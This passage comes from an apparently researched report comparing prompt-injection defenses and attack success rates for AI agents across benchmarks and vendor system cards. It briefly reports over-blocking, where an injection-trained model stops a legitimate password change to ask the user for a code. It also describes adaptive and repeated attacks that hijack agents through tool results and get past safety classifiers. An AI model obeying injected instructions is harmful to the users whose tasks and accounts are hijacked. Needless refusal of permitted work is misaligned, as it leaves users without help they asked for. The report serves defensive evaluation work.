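| ProtectAI | 1.7% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 41.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

With ProtectAI, the agent completed only one of 60 tasks, and nearly a fifth of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. The filter evidently removed more of the content the user needed than of the injected content. Progent also kept the agent from completing most tasks, as it had in the ROPE tests on this benchmark.

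CaMeL scored zero on every measure in the AgentDyn tests, including attack success, with every model. The zero for attack success doesn't show that CaMeL is secure, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to hijack. The zero for utility is also hard to interpret, because CaMeL needs policies written for each environment. Ma and colleagues left it out of their own run for that reason. The result reflects the work of setting CaMeL up for new tasks more than how it would perform afterwards.

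Over-blocking also affects models trained to resist injection. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The original model finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, because it has learned to distrust directions in tool results, including those it needs for the task.

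Dhouib and colleagues' own training method includes tasks that require the agent to follow legitimate directions in tool results. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success on a Gemma model from 39.5 to 1.0 percent and lowered utility by only one percentage point. But they tested it only with static attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2 percent to 96 percent, so the security result for Dhouib and colleagues' method is less convincing than the utility result.

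### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can often try more than once, by sending another email or opening another issue, so a small success rate per attempt can become a large one overall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a test by the security company Gray Swan on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

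If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ,

which is about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt works 9.4 percent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 4.7 percent, but the rate after ten is about 31 percent, and it can never exceed 50.

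The independent calculation therefore overstates the risk, but a company that looked only at the first figure would greatly underestimate it. The other leading models of the time did worse. In Anthropic's chart, which Willison reproduces, the attack success rate rose from 12.5 percent at one attempt to 92.0 percent at a hundred for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 12.6 to 87.8 percent for GPT-5.1.

These attempts were repeated but were not adapted to the defense. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing, Gray Swan reused attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The chart's title includes the phrase "prompt-injection style attacks", so the figures may also include attacks typed directly by a user. Anthropic also warns in the card that attackers with time to study a particular weakness would probably do better.

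Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 against an attacker that revised its attempts. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent with extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on the first attempt and 10.0 percent of the time within 200 attempts. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 17.7 and 70.0 percent. When Opus 4.5 controlled a computer screen with extended reasoning, no attack succeeded. Without extended reasoning, 28.6 percent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

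The screen control test was small, possibly only 14 scenarios, because all the rates for 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth. A sample that small would explain why Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do slightly worse with added safeguards than without them, since the difference is one scenario.

### What is known about newer models

AutoDojo's largest increases in attack success were on older or smaller models that were easy to attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its adaptive attacks succeeded only 1.8 percent of the time with no defense, so the benefit of any defense is hard to measure on that model. But on the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with none for static attacks.

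Anthropic has published more figures for its 2026 models, but they show no simple trend. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all attacks in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the model controlled a screen with extended reasoning on, the attacker succeeded 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 had been zero under what look like similar conditions. The test probably became harder, because Anthropic had said it would develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 resisted the old ones.

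The browser tests show a similar jump in the success rate without safeguards. Anthropic reported that 8.0 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the figures for Opus 4.8, from May, as 31.5 and 0.5 percent. Earlier models did worse than Opus 4.8 in the same table, which again suggests a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model.

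In these browser tests, most of the protection came from safeguards around the model, including a classifier that looks for injections. This kind of defense failed in the study by Nasr and colleagues. It is unclear how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had studied the classifier for as long as the attackers in that study had studied theirs.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5, released in July, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. That is a large improvement, but the headline overstates the result. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2 percent. Zenity presented working attacks on Claude's browser extension in August, although the extension may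 have been running an earlier model.

In Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, which isn't limited to browsers, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on that type of test. Other companies' results are harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connected services.

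Google DeepMind researchers think tests built on collections of human-written attacks are close to the end of their usefulness. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted a team of AI attackers in 87 percent of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries and in 66 percent when they had up to 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1 to 5 percent of scenarios even when the attackers had only 150 queries.

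The testers had switched off Google's defenses outside the model, and the attackers tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health measurement. A model may be more likely to do that than to send money to a stranger. Harmless actions still matter for permissions, because several tool calls that each look harmless can do damage together.
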